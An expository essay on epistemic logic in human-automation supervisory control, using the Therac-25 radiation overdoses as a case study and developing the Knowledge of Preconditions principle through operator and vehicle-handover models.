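# What operators and automation need to know about each other in supervisory control

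## Supervisory control, and what it means for an operator or a machine to know something

In supervisory control, an automated system senses, decides and acts from moment to moment, while a person, called the operator, sets its goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. A pilot supervises an autopilot in this way, and a power station technician supervises the computers that run the plant. Each side has information that the other may lack. For example, the autopilot has its current mode and sensor readings, while the pilot has an instruction just received by radio. A designer therefore has to decide what the operator must know about the automation, and may also have to decide what the automation must know about the operator.

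The usual account of the operator's job comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who chaired a US National Research Council workshop on supervisory control in February 1983. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the term by analogy with a supervisor of people, who gives general directives that staff turn into detailed actions, and who receives summaries of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In the strict sense, the term covers only systems in which the computer closes the control loop itself, measuring the effects of its actions and correcting them under a blanket authorisation from the operator. In a broader sense, it also covers computers that only condense data for display, or expand a command into detailed steps, without acting on feedback.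 The two can look alike to the operator, who sees and acts through the computer in both cases, so she may not know which kind she is using.

Sheridan and Hennessy described the operator's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience in order to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other at short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning over much longer ones. The simplest interventions need almost no communication, as when an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and pushes the button that reopens the closing doors. In a short essay, Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six functions, with the diagnosis of problems as a step of its own. (Control theorists also use the phrase "supervisory control" for automatic controllers of event-driven systems, which, as in *Marking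 Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026), observe the events in a plant and forbid those that would break its specification.)

In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Yoram Moses and Marcia Shamo (2013) reduce Sheridan's account of supervisory control to commanding a system in accordance with its specification, monitoring it, and identifying and correcting its anomalies. On their reading, these tasks require the operator to know the system's current state and the rules that separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Sheridan and Hennessy had already pointed out that a supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of every event in it, and might not be able to digest the information if she had it. Their ideal system would give her what a particular decision calls for "but no more". Stating which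 facts those are requires a definition of knowing exact enough to check against a design.

### Knowing as truth in every situation one cannot rule out

The definition of knowledge that Moses and Shamo used comes from the study of computer networks, where the parts of a system must cooperate although none has complete information about it. It starts from a set of agents, which can be people, robots, processors or any other parts of the system whose information matters. For supervisory control, Moses and Shamo use three agents: the operator *h*, the automation *a*, and the environment *e*, which stands for everything else relevant, such as the weather or a traffic light.

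At each moment every agent is in a local state, which is all the information available to it. A driver's local state includes the dashboard and the view through the windscreen, and the car's includes its sensor readings and memory. The three local states together make up the global state of the system at that moment, written (s_e, s_h, s_a). A run is a function *r* that assigns a global state *r*(*m*) to every time *m*, and so describes one complete history of the system. The designer models a system as the set *R* of all runs that could occur.

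Two moments, in the same run or in different ones, are indistinguishable to an agent if it has the same local state in both. An agent knows a fact *p* at a given moment if *p* is true at every moment, in every run of *R*, that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. K_h p means "the operator knows p", and K_a p means "the automation knows p". An agent can know only what is true, because the present moment is indistinguishable from itself, so *p* must be true now for the agent to know it. Logicians call this property the knowledge axiom.

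Moses and Shamo illustrate the idea with a car's warning light for low brake fluid. Suppose first that the light never fails, so it comes on when the fluid drops below a critical level and stays dark otherwise. A driver who sees that the light is dark knows that the fluid is above the critical level, because it is above that level in every situation that fits what she sees. She does not know whether the brake system is leaking, because the light also stays dark if a leak has not yet brought the fluid below that level.

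If the bulb can burn out, a driver who sees a dark light no longer knows that she has enough fluid, because the fluid could be critically low and the bulb dead. She lacks that knowledge even when the bulb works and the reservoir is full, because her local state is the same in both cases. If burning out is the only possible fault, she still knows that the fluid is low when the light is on. If the light can also come on by mistake, she can't know from a lit light that the fluid is low or from a dark one that she has enough.

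On the good day, the driver and the dashboard are the same in both cases, and only the set of possible runs differs. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, makes the same point with a message that arrives after one time step. If every message arrives in one step, the sender knows at that moment that hers has arrived. If messages can be lost or delayed, she does not know this, even though her history is identical. A claim that an operator "knows" something is therefore only as good as the designer's list of what can happen. Omitting a real fault from the list credits the operator with knowledge she does not have, while including every conceivable fault means she knows next to nothing about the plant. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, note that one could also attach probabilities to the runs, but knowledge as defined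 here is all or nothing. An operator does not know a fact if it is false in even one possible run that she cannot distinguish from the actual one, however unlikely that run is.

### Machines that know, and values that machines merely hold

The definition applies to machines as well as people, and engineers were talking this way before anyone had made it precise. Halpern and Moses observed that designers of communication protocols habitually reason that once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it "knows" that the packet has arrived and can discard its copy. Under the definition, this means that the packet has arrived in every possible run that puts the program in the same local state. The designer works this out from outside the system, and the program itself need not compare anything or have a mental life.

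Moses applies the idea even to a bedside lamp. When the switch is OFF, it can be said to know that the lamp is not lit. For the switch to know in the ON position that the lamp is lit, the bulb must never burn out, and the cord and plug must be sound, in every run of the system. "The automation knows p" means that an internal state of the machine is dependably linked to a fact about the world, not that the machine has beliefs. This link matters to the designer because a machine can act only on its local state.

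For people, the definition errs in the other direction. It credits them with every logical consequence of what they know, so a perfect reasoner playing chess would know the outcome after the first move, an example Moses and Shamo recall from the artificial intelligence literature. They therefore added a second notion, bounded knowledge, which counts only what the operator can conclude from the display and her training with a limited amount of reasoning. K_h is still useful as an upper limit on what she can know, because no amount of reasoning will let her distinguish two situations that look exactly the same to her.

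People also use "know" for what a machine has in its memory, which is a different sense of the word. Halpern and Moses distinguish a processor that has a fact written in its database from one whose information implies the fact. A value that the automation has stored and acts on is a held value. Suppose a car's brake fluid is low, but its memory contains the entry "brake fluid sufficient" because a float in the reservoir has stuck. The car holds that value and acts on it, but it does not know that the fluid is sufficient, because that is false. Even a correct entry may not be knowledge. If floats sometimes stick, a car with a working float and plenty of fluid is in the same local state as a car with a stuck float and very little fluid, so neither knows the level.

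A program can also know something without having a stored entry for it. Moses describes a program that must find the largest number in a network. Every message takes exactly one time step, and each node passes on only numbers larger than any it has passed on before. If the farthest node is three steps away, then after three steps the program knows that the largest number it has seen is the largest in the network, because any larger number would have arrived by then. It knows this even though no message contained that fact.

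The distinction matters most when the automation is wrong. If the car holds "sufficient" for the fluid when there is too little, it does not know that the fluid is sufficient, so the operator cannot know that it knows this. But she can know that the car *holds* "sufficient" and that the entry is false, which is what she needs in order to distrust its next action. A requirement that she know what the automation holds would therefore cover this case, unlike a requirement that she know what it knows.

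### Four things a requirement can demand

Let *p* be the fact that the brake fluid is critically low. With two agents, a design requirement about *p* can take four basic forms.

| Statement | In words | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| K_h p | The operator knows p. | The driver is aware that the fluid is low. |
| K_h K_a p | The operator knows that the automation knows p. | The driver can tell that the car has correctly detected the low fluid, and can count on whatever it does about it. |
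| K_a p | The automation knows p. | The car has dependably detected the low fluid. |
| K_a K_h p | The automation knows that the operator knows p. | The car can tell that the driver is aware of the low fluid. |

K_h K_a p and K_a K_h p are examples of nested knowledge, meaning knowledge about another agent's knowledge. Nesting can go deeper, as in K_h K_a K_h p, where the driver knows that the car knows that she knows p. This might be how she understands why a warning chime has stopped.

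Nested statements are stronger than unnested ones. If the driver knows that the car knows the fluid is low, then she knows that the fluid is low, because whatever the car knows is true. The reverse does not hold, since a driver who finds a puddle under the car and checks the reservoir knows that the fluid is low but may not know whether the car has detected it. Likewise, K_a K_h p implies both K_a p and K_h p, so a car cannot know that its driver is aware of a danger unless the car itself has a dependable sign of that danger.

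How hard K_a K_h p is to achieve depends on what the model includes in the operator's local state, a choice that is easy to overlook. Moses and Shamo build that state from what the interface shows, assuming that the display is good enough and conspicuous enough for the task. A lit warning light is then part of the driver's local state whether or not she glances at it, so the car can know that she knows just by verifying that the light is lit. If her local state contains only what she has actually taken in, the car's state is the same whether she has read the warning or was looking at the road, so the car does not know that she knows. An "acknowledge" button helps only to the extent that drivers don't press it by reflex. Either choice is compatible with the formalism, so anyone who writes a requirement of this kind has to say which one they mean.

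### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses define a fact *p* as common knowledge in a group when everyone knows *p*, everyone knows that everyone knows *p*, and so on without end. For one operator and one automated system, this means that K_h p, K_a p, K_h K_a p, K_a K_h p and every longer chain are true.

An old puzzle, which Halpern and Moses analyse, illustrates the difference between the levels. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. Their father now announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons likewise,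 and when the father asks again, both say yes. The announcement helped even though each child already knew it, because the father told them together. Telling each child in secret would not have helped.

People often reach common knowledge this way, for instance when they shake hands on an agreement. It is much harder for agents that communicate by messages. Each delivered message adds at most one level, and Halpern and Moses proved that no exchange of messages produces common knowledge when delivery is not guaranteed. They mention one exception, a group of processors that base all their knowledge on one shared memory, for which all the levels are equivalent. A cockpit display works as such a memory only if the pilot's information is exactly what the display contains, which is the same assumption that made K_a K_h p easy to establish.

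### The question of 2013

Moses and Shamo left nested knowledge out of their analysis but included it in their closing list of research directions. They wrote that it is natural to say an operator may need to know what the automation knows, and asked when it is "useful (and meaningful)" to talk about the automation knowing what a person or other automated agents know. They thought robots in search and rescue, personal assistance and physical therapy clearly need this kind of knowledge, and wondered whether human-automation systems could be classified by the kind of shared knowledge they require.

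Sheridan and Hennessy came close to the subject three decades earlier, when they wrote that a computer meant to support an operator's chosen strategies must have a model of that operator's decision style and preferences. Such a model describes a person's habits. Even if perfectly accurate, it could be the same whether or not she noticed a warning light on a particular morning, while K_a K_h p depends on whether she noticed it.

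The two adjectives in the 2013 question, "meaningful" and "useful", set separate conditions, and a system can meet either without the other. Saying that the automation knows what the operator knows is meaningful only if something in the machine's local state, such as a reply, a control movement or the direction of her gaze, varies dependably with the operator's. It is useful only if the machine would then do something different, such as repeat a warning or delay handing over control.

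## Theory: proving that an operator cannot know enough, with the Therac-25 as the case

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. In two of them, the operator corrected a typing error and the screen displayed the correction, but the machine treated the patient without having processed the correction. Moses and Shamo used this failure as the test case for their theory, proving that no operator of the machine, as they modelled it, could have had the knowledge needed to supervise it.

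### The overdoses at Tyler

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a beam of electrons over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the beam struck a target that converted it into X-rays, and a filter evened them out. Because the filter absorbed much of the radiation, X-ray mode needed about a hundred times as much beam current as electron mode. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The basic danger of such a machine is that it might deliver the X-ray current while the turntable leaves the filter out of the beam. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. In the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software instead.

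On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons. This was a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values as they were. The screen marked the parameters as verified and displayed "beam ready", so she pressed the key that turned on the beam. The patient's prescription was for 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations put the actual dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second over an area about a centimetre across. For comparison, a dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it.

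The machine then shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that none of the clinic's manuals explained. The screen also showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 ordered, because the intense beam had saturated the sensors that measured the dose. The operator was used to harmless stoppages of this kind, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. She could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died of the overdose five months later.

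AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, saw "beam ready" again, and turned on the beam. That patient died three weeks later.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and went through the operator's keystrokes with her until they could reproduce "Malfunction 54". They found that the overdose depended on how fast she typed. When the cursor reached the bottom line of the screen, the program treated data entry as complete and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits during that time, but an error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. If the operator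 went back, changed the mode from X-rays to electrons and returned to the bottom line within the eight seconds, this part of the program missed the change and kept the beam settings for X-rays. Another part, which positioned the turntable, used the corrected entry. The patient therefore received a narrow electron beam at the current intended for X-rays.

Moses and Shamo simplify this slightly by saying that the machine treated the patient according to the original data, when it actually combined part of the old prescription with part of the new one. The difference doesn't affect their argument, because both accounts agree that treatment began although the machine had not processed the correction, and that nothing on the screen showed this.

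### From the screen to a conclusion in three steps

Working out what the operator could have known requires a model of how she reaches conclusions. The standard definition of knowledge assumes that she reasons perfectly, a problem logicians call logical omniscience. It also rules out false beliefs, but designers need to describe operators whom a display has misled. Moses and Shamo therefore built up a definition of the operator's bounded knowledge, written K̂_h, in three steps.

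The first step lists the facts that the interface presents to the operator in her local state, such as clock readings, indicator lights and aural warnings. These facts are her explicit knowledge. The second step adds what she recognizes without effort. For example, a driver on a residential street who reads 70 miles per hour on the dashboard sees at once that she is speeding. The third step applies a finite set of rules from the operator's training, each of the form "if these facts hold, conclude *p*".

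Their worked example is a pilot on final approach. The indicators show that the flaps are not fully extended and the landing gear is up (step one). She sees immediately that the aircraft is not configured for landing (step two). She has been trained that an aircraft on final approach must have full flaps and its gear down and locked, so she concludes that she has to go around, meaning climb away and set up the landing again (step three).

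The operator applies her rules only once, so she cannot use the conclusion of one rule to apply another. Suppose a plant's manual contains the rule "if A, then B" and, on another page, "if B, then C". An operator who sees A concludes B, but she does not conclude C unless her training also included the rule "if A, then C". Moses and Shamo justify this limit by arguing that the pace of the work rarely gives an operator time for a chain of inferences. They leave open how many separate one-step conclusions she can draw at once.

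K̂_h *p* is true when *p* is on the list that these steps produce, and false otherwise. The construction does not guarantee that the items on the list are true, or even consistent. A false display reading puts a falsehood on the list at step one, and a mistaken rule adds one at step three.

### Soundness and adequacy

The list can be wrong or leave out something vital, so Moses and Shamo call an operator's knowledge satisfactory for supervisory control only if the list meets two conditions.

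A system is *sound* if everything the operator concludes is true. Every fact she gets from steps one and two must be true whenever she gets it, and every rule from her training must hold in every situation that can occur. A car whose low-fluid light can fail is unsound if its driver takes an unlit light to mean that there is enough fluid.

To define adequacy, they introduce the statement *p_bad*, "the current state of the system is not acceptable", which the designer spells out for each system. A system is *adequate* if it is sound and the operator concludes *p_bad* in every state where it is true. Without the soundness requirement, a system whose operator always believed something was wrong would count as adequate.

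They illustrate a failure of adequacy with a designer who is trying to save money. Wheels are either up or down, the designer reasons, so a single "wheels up" indicator will do. But landing is safe only when the wheels are locked down, and while they are still moving the indicator shows the same thing as when they are locked: "not up". The indicator is never wrong, and yet the pilot can't tell whether she may land. It is worth trying to solve her problem by training. There are only so many things a trainer could tell her to conclude from "not up" as she comes in to land:

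| Conclusion taught | If the wheels are still moving | If the wheels are locked down |
|---|---|---|
| "The wheels are locked." | False, so the system is unsound | True |
| "The wheels are not locked." | True | False, so the system is unsound |
| No conclusion either way | She misses a bad state, so the system is inadequate | No harm |

Every row fails in at least one column. The pilot's local state is the same in both columns, so she will draw the same conclusion in both, whatever she has learned.

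### Why no training can make up for a missing signal

Theorem 1 of Moses and Shamo generalizes this observation. If a system is sound, then K̂_h *p* implies K_h *p* for every statement *p*, which means that the operator knows, in the standard sense, whatever she concludes by the three steps.

To prove this, suppose that the operator concludes *p* in local state *l*. At any other moment, in any possible run, when she is also in *l*, she concludes *p* too, because the three steps take only *l* as input. The system is sound, so *p* is true at that moment. Hence *p* is true at every moment that she cannot distinguish from the present one, which is the definition of K_h *p*.

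Corollary 2 is the contrapositive. If the operator does not know *p* in the standard sense, then in a sound system she does not conclude *p* by the three steps, whatever rules she has learned. Designers can therefore test a system without any psychology, by looking for a bad state in which the operator's local state is the same as in some acceptable state. If they find one, then K_h *p_bad* is false there, and they have to change the design because no training can make the system both sound and adequate.

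The test can prove that a design is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. A control room might display a hundred raw readings that together are enough to work out whether the plant is safe, but only through a calculation that nobody could do at the console. The design would pass because a perfect reasoner would know the answer, even though the actual operator would not.

### The proof for the Therac-25

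The model of the Therac-25 has two agents, the operator and the machine. Moses and Shamo omit the environment because the machine is deterministic. The operator's local state records whether she has entered data and, if so, modified them, and whether the machine is not ready, ready or treating. She reads all of this from the screen. The machine's local state records whether it has data, whether the data include a modification, and its own status.

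The proof compares two runs of this system, one in which the machine registers the operator's edit and one in which it misses the edit.

| Stage | Run with the lost edit | Run with the registered edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator has entered nothing. | The operator has entered nothing. |
| 2 | She has entered the prescription. | She has entered the prescription. |
| 3 | She has modified it while the machine was processing the original, and the screen shows "ready". | The machine has processed the original. |
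| 4 | The machine is treating the patient without the modification. | She has modified the prescription. |
| 5 | | The machine has processed the modification, and the screen shows "ready". |
| 6 | | The machine is treating the patient with the modification. |

At the last stage of both runs, the operator's screen shows modified data and a machine that is treating, so her local state is the same. But the state of the system is bad in the run with the lost edit and acceptable in the run with the registered edit. She therefore does not know *p_bad* in the run with the lost edit, and by Corollary 2 no training could make her knowledge adequate. Similarly, just before she turns on the beam, the message that the machine is ready is true in the run with the registered edit and false in the other, so an operator who takes it at face value has an unsound system.

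The paper's formula for the bad state omits the condition that the operator has modified the data. In words, the paper defines the state as one in which the operator has modified the data and the machine is treating without having processed the modification. The printed formula, ¬p₄ ∧ p₆, requires only that the machine has not processed modified data and is treating. Read literally, it would count every ordinary treatment as bad if the operator had never edited anything. Adding p₃, the paper's symbol for "modified data entry is complete", gives p₃ ∧ ¬p₄ ∧ p₆, which matches the wording. The proof still holds with this correction, because the operator edits the data in both runs.

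A more serious limitation is that Moses and Shamo include only the current screen in the operator's local state, so the model has no record of what she saw before. When the edit is registered, the screen passes through a stage with modified data and a machine that is not yet ready, a stage it skips when the edit is lost. An operator who remembered every screen perfectly and had a full list of what the machine can do could therefore tell the two runs apart. The proof, and the claim that "no training could help", depend on the assumption that she goes by the current screen. That is a fair assumption about someone who has entered hundreds of prescriptions, and before Hager's investigation she had no reason to look for a missing stage.

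Training could also have changed what the operator did, even if it could not have told her which run she was in. An operator who knew that the machine sometimes lost edits could have cleared and retyped the whole prescription after a mistake instead of editing it. On 15 April 1986, AECL wrote to the clinics ordering this, and told them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix the switch open with electrical tape. Leveson and Turner report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not accept the letter as a notification, because it described neither the defect nor the hazard.

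### Repairing the design

To repair the design, Moses and Shamo propose an indicator that depends on whether the machine has processed the latest data. The "ready" indicator turns red when the operator edits the prescription, and the machine displays that it is ready only after it has processed the new values. The operator can then always tell an unprocessed edit from a processed one. She concludes "ready to treat" only when it is true, so the system is sound in this respect. Moses and Shamo refer to a Theorem 4 that proves the repaired design satisfactory, but their appendix only sketches the argument.

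This indicator shows the operator whether the machine has registered her correction. She already knew that she had ordered electrons, and the screen showed the same, so she was missing information about the machine's state, not about the patient or the prescription. The repair therefore meets an operator requirement, that she know which prescription the machine holds and will act on.

Moses and Shamo state the requirement as K_h p₄, meaning that the operator knows p₄, where p₄ stands for "the machine has processed the modified data". This implies the nested version, that she knows the machine knows p₄. The machine's own local state determines whether it has processed the data, so whenever p₄ is true, the machine knows it in the formal sense. If the operator knows p₄, then p₄ is true in every situation she cannot rule out, and in each of those the machine knows it, so she also knows that the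 machine knows it. The same reasoning applies to any fact that the machine's local state determines, so a designer can often write a requirement about the automation's internal state without mentioning the automation's knowledge.

Another way to repair the design is to prevent the bad state from occurring. Moses and Shamo's proposal draws on this approach when they suggest that an edit might also disable any further action by the machine. If the machine cannot turn on the beam until it has processed the edit, the operator has nothing to detect, and adequacy holds trivially even if she never looks at the red light.

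The Therac-20's software had the same error as the Therac-25's. At the University of Chicago, where students learned on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week, and then not for months. He traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited the data. The error had killed two people in Tyler, but in Chicago it only blew fuses because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

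The corrections that regulators eventually accepted for the Therac-25 were mostly of this preventive kind. AECL changed the software so that it would register quick edits. It also added a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and another that checked the turntable's position independently of the computer. Leveson and Turner reach a conclusion close to Corollary 2, that one cannot make operators responsible for verifying the software "without providing them with some means of detecting errors". But their main advice is to keep the hardware interlocks when adding computer control. A designer who finds an undetectable bad state can add a signal or remove the state. Removing it, where possible, has the advantage of not depending on anyone to read a signal.

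### What the model leaves out

Moses and Shamo assume that the operator reads the signal, since whatever the display shows belongs to her explicit knowledge. But Therac-25 operators saw malfunction messages often. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, because they were common and most had nothing to do with patient safety. In the model, a red light on that console would have changed the operator's local state at once, but its effect on an actual operator would have depended on how often it had come on for no good reason.

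Reasoning also takes no time in the model, so the operator has all her conclusions as soon as she enters a local state. Moses and Shamo acknowledge this simplification and keep it because the alternative is cumbersome. The bad state in their model begins when treatment does, and at Tyler the beam delivered the overdose in less than a second, so an operator who recognised the bad state immediately would still have been too late. Adequacy as they define it guarantees that she recognises a bad state once it exists, but to protect the patient she had to know that the machine was ready before she turned on the beam. Their repair does give her that knowledge, but through the indicator's effect on soundness and not through the requirement that she detect bad states.

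The model also stops at the start of treatment, so it leaves out the operator's second decision in the March accident. After the first burst, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading of 6 units out of 202. An AECL technician later testified that the code meant a dose either too high or too low. If so, the operator could not have determined from the code alone which had happened, and the dose reading wrongly suggested that it was too low. A longer model would have to include this stage, where better information could still have prevented the second burst.

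The model represents a false belief only as a false item on the operator's list. K̂_h can represent her wrongly concluding that the machine is ready, but the model does not explain why she keeps a mistaken conclusion despite contrary evidence. The operator who testified had learned during her instruction that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. In Marietta, Georgia, where the first of the six accidents happened, the patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. The model could represent the belief behind that reply only as a false rule in the third step. Moses and Shamo name the distinction between knowledge and belief as a subject for further work.

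The proof's largest limit is that it covers only the runs listed in the model. It finds the flaw in the Therac-25 because the lost edit was already known and included, and the paper acknowledges that the faults in this case were identified in advance. The list did not include the fault behind an accident in January 1987 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. The software there skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero, and because the counter could not go above 255, it returned to zero every 256th time the program went through its set-up routine. An operator pressed the "set" button at such a moment, and the console displayed "beam ready" with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient. Nobody had edited anything, so the repaired indicator would have shown that the machine was ready, and by the model's standards the operator would have known it. The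 investigators also could not establish which errors had caused the three earliest accidents, so no one could have listed the possible runs for those.

Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain why this kind of model is difficult to extend to aircraft. Engineers can model the machine because they designed it, and the environment from knowledge of the domain, but a model of the person has to account for psychological and social factors that are hard to describe formally. Wang and Pinto consider properties such as trust and situational awareness useful in engineering, though hard to define precisely or measure directly. The three steps of Moses and Shamo avoid this difficulty by describing what an operator could conclude and leaving out most of what leads her to conclude it. The steps can therefore be used to prove that a design is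 impossible to supervise, but not to predict how well anyone will supervise a design that passes.

Finally, because Moses and Shamo left out nested knowledge, their theorems concern only one agent's knowledge at a time, and nothing the machine does in their model depends on what the operator knows. The Therac-25 gives a reason to go further. In the run with the lost edit, the operator knew she had changed the prescription, but the machine's local state in the model was the same as if she had not. Neither could detect the bad state alone, but anyone who saw both local states would have recognised it. Logicians call this distributed knowledge, and Moses and Shamo mention it among their directions for research. In the actual machine, the computer's memory alone held both the corrected mode and the beam settings for the old one, and Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that compared them.

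## Theory: how a specification determines who must know what about whom

Moses and Shamo assumed that an operator must recognise every unacceptable state, and asked whether a design lets her do so. They had no comparable assumption about what a machine should know about its operator. Specifications seldom supply one, because designers usually write them as rules about actions, such as "the machine may turn on the beam only if it has processed the latest prescription", and leave knowledge out. Three years later, Moses proved that rules of this form already determine what the agent who acts must know.

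### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

Moses gives the example of a bank that programs its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but when she asks for cash, the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses. The rule concerns only her account, but the machine would be in the same local state if the account were empty, so a machine that paid her would also pay a customer with no money. To follow the rule, the machine therefore has to know that a customer has enough money before it pays.

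Under the general version, called the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, if a fact must be true for an agent to take an action, the agent must also know that it is true. The theorem behind the principle uses two definitions.

- A fact *p* is a *necessary condition* for an agent's action in a system *R* if *p* is true at every moment, in every run of *R*, at which the agent performs the action.
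- An action is *conscious* for an agent in *R* if the agent's local state completely determines whether it performs the action. An agent that is in the same local state at two moments performs the action at both or at neither.

By the theorem, if an action is conscious for agent *i* and *p* is a necessary condition for it, then K_i p is also a necessary condition. To prove this, suppose the agent performs the action at some moment without knowing *p*. Then *p* is false at some moment, perhaps in another run, when the agent has the same local state. Since the action is conscious, the agent performs it then too, so *p* is not a necessary condition, which contradicts the assumption.

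A program that follows a fixed rule performs only "conscious" actions in this sense, without any awareness, provided it gets a turn at every time step. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022), which applies the principle to deterministic protocols, likewise assumes that a process repeats its action in the same state only if it is active at the time. Moses notes that the theorem as it stands does not cover asynchronous systems, though he says that variants of it do. Otherwise it holds for any timing, any network and any kind of agent. He applies the idea to a jellyfish that never stings its own flesh, whose stinging cells must have some way of telling its body from anything else.

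The principle gives a necessary but not a sufficient condition, since a cash machine that never paid anyone would also obey the bank's rule. It can still show that a protocol is wrong, according to *Fire!* (2021), a paper on getting agents in a network to act together, because a correct protocol never lets an agent act without the required knowledge. It also helps designers make a protocol as fast as possible, by having each agent act as soon as it has that knowledge. Moses adds that an engineer must both get the information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has it.

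### Requirements on the operator and on the machine

Answering the question of 2013 with this principle goes a short step beyond both papers, since Moses does not discuss supervisory control, while Moses and Shamo leave the question open. A rule creates an operator requirement when it makes an operator's action depend on a fact about the automation. For example, if an operator may turn on the beam only when the machine has processed her edit, she must know that it has.

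A reverse requirement follows when a rule makes the automation's action depend on what the operator knows. Suppose a self-driving car may hand control only to a driver who knows that the lane ahead is closed. The necessary condition for the handover is K_h (closed), so by the principle the car must know that the driver knows, or K_a K_h (closed). A car that steers around the closure by itself must know that the lane is closed, but it doesn't need to know what its driver knows. If no rule makes one agent's action depend on the other's state or knowledge, the principle produces neither requirement.

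The Therac-25 is a good test of this reading because its designers could have made either the operator or the machine responsible for knowing that an edit had been processed. If the operator's key press turns on the beam directly, the rule restricts her action, so she must know that the machine has processed the edit. An interlock like the one Moses and Shamo suggested keeps the beam off until the machine has processed the edit. The rule then restricts the machine's action, so the machine must know that it has processed the edit, and the operator need not.

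Supervisors also have duties, such as stopping the plant whenever it is in a bad state. A duty alone does not require knowledge, because an operator could fulfil it by stopping the plant whenever she was in doubt. But if she must also never stop the plant needlessly, she stops it in exactly the bad states. By the principle, she knows that the state is bad whenever she stops the plant, so she knows it in every bad state. This is the adequacy condition of Moses and Shamo, stated for K_h. A designer who can tolerate some needless stops can therefore require less knowledge of the operator than adequacy does.

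The theorem does not strictly apply to a human operator, because people do not perform conscious actions in the technical sense. An operator may press a key on one day and hesitate on another, although the screen is the same. A designer can get around this by including in *R* every choice the operator might make. Suppose she might press the key whenever the screen shows "ready", and the screen sometimes shows "ready" before the machine has processed an edit. Then *R* contains a run in which she presses the key at such a moment and breaks the rule. Every screen at which she might press the key must therefore rule out an unprocessed edit, even though nobody can predict when she will press it. This argument extends the theorem informally, and Moses says only that variants for nondeterministic protocols exist.

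The other reason is that knowledge can be valuable without being required in this sense. Learning is one of the steps in Sheridan's cycle, and an operator who understands what the automation knew yesterday may plan better tomorrow, even if none of her actions today depends on it. The principle identifies the knowledge without which the system will eventually violate its specification. Designers who want operators or machines to know more need another argument, such as evidence that it improves performance.

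### A lane closure in four states

A small model of the handover shows how these requirements work in practice. The car sounds a chime as soon as it detects that the lane ahead is closed, and the driver presses a button to acknowledge it. There are four states:

1. The lane is open.
2. The lane is closed, but the driver has not noticed the alert.
3. The driver has noticed the alert.
4. The car has registered the driver's acknowledgement.

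The car observes the lane and the acknowledgement, so it cannot tell state 2 from state 3. The driver observes only the alert, so she cannot tell state 1 from state 2. She also cannot tell state 3 from state 4, because she cannot see whether the car has registered her button press. Checking each statement against the states that an agent cannot tell apart gives the following results, where *p* is "the lane is closed".

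| State | K_h p | K_a p | K_h K_a p | K_a K_h p | K_h K_a K_h p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lane open | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2. Closed, driver not alerted | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 3. Driver alerted | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4. Acknowledgement registered | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

In state 3 the driver knows that the lane is closed, but the car does not know that she knows, because its local state is the same as in state 2, where she has noticed nothing. A car that handed over in state 3 would therefore also hand over in state 2, so a car that follows the rule hands over only in state 4.

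This result assumes that drivers press the button only after taking in the alert. If some drivers silence chimes by habit, the model needs another state, in which the car has registered an acknowledgement but the driver has not taken in the alert. The car cannot tell that state from state 4, so K_a K_h p is false everywhere and the rule never permits the car to hand over. A designer would have to find a better sign of awareness or weaken the rule.

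K_h K_a K_h p is false even in state 4, because the driver cannot rule out state 3, where the car does not know that she knows p. A confirmation light that comes on when the car registers the acknowledgement lets her tell the two states apart. Neither agent can then mistake state 4 for any other, so all the longer chains are also true there, and the closure is common knowledge.

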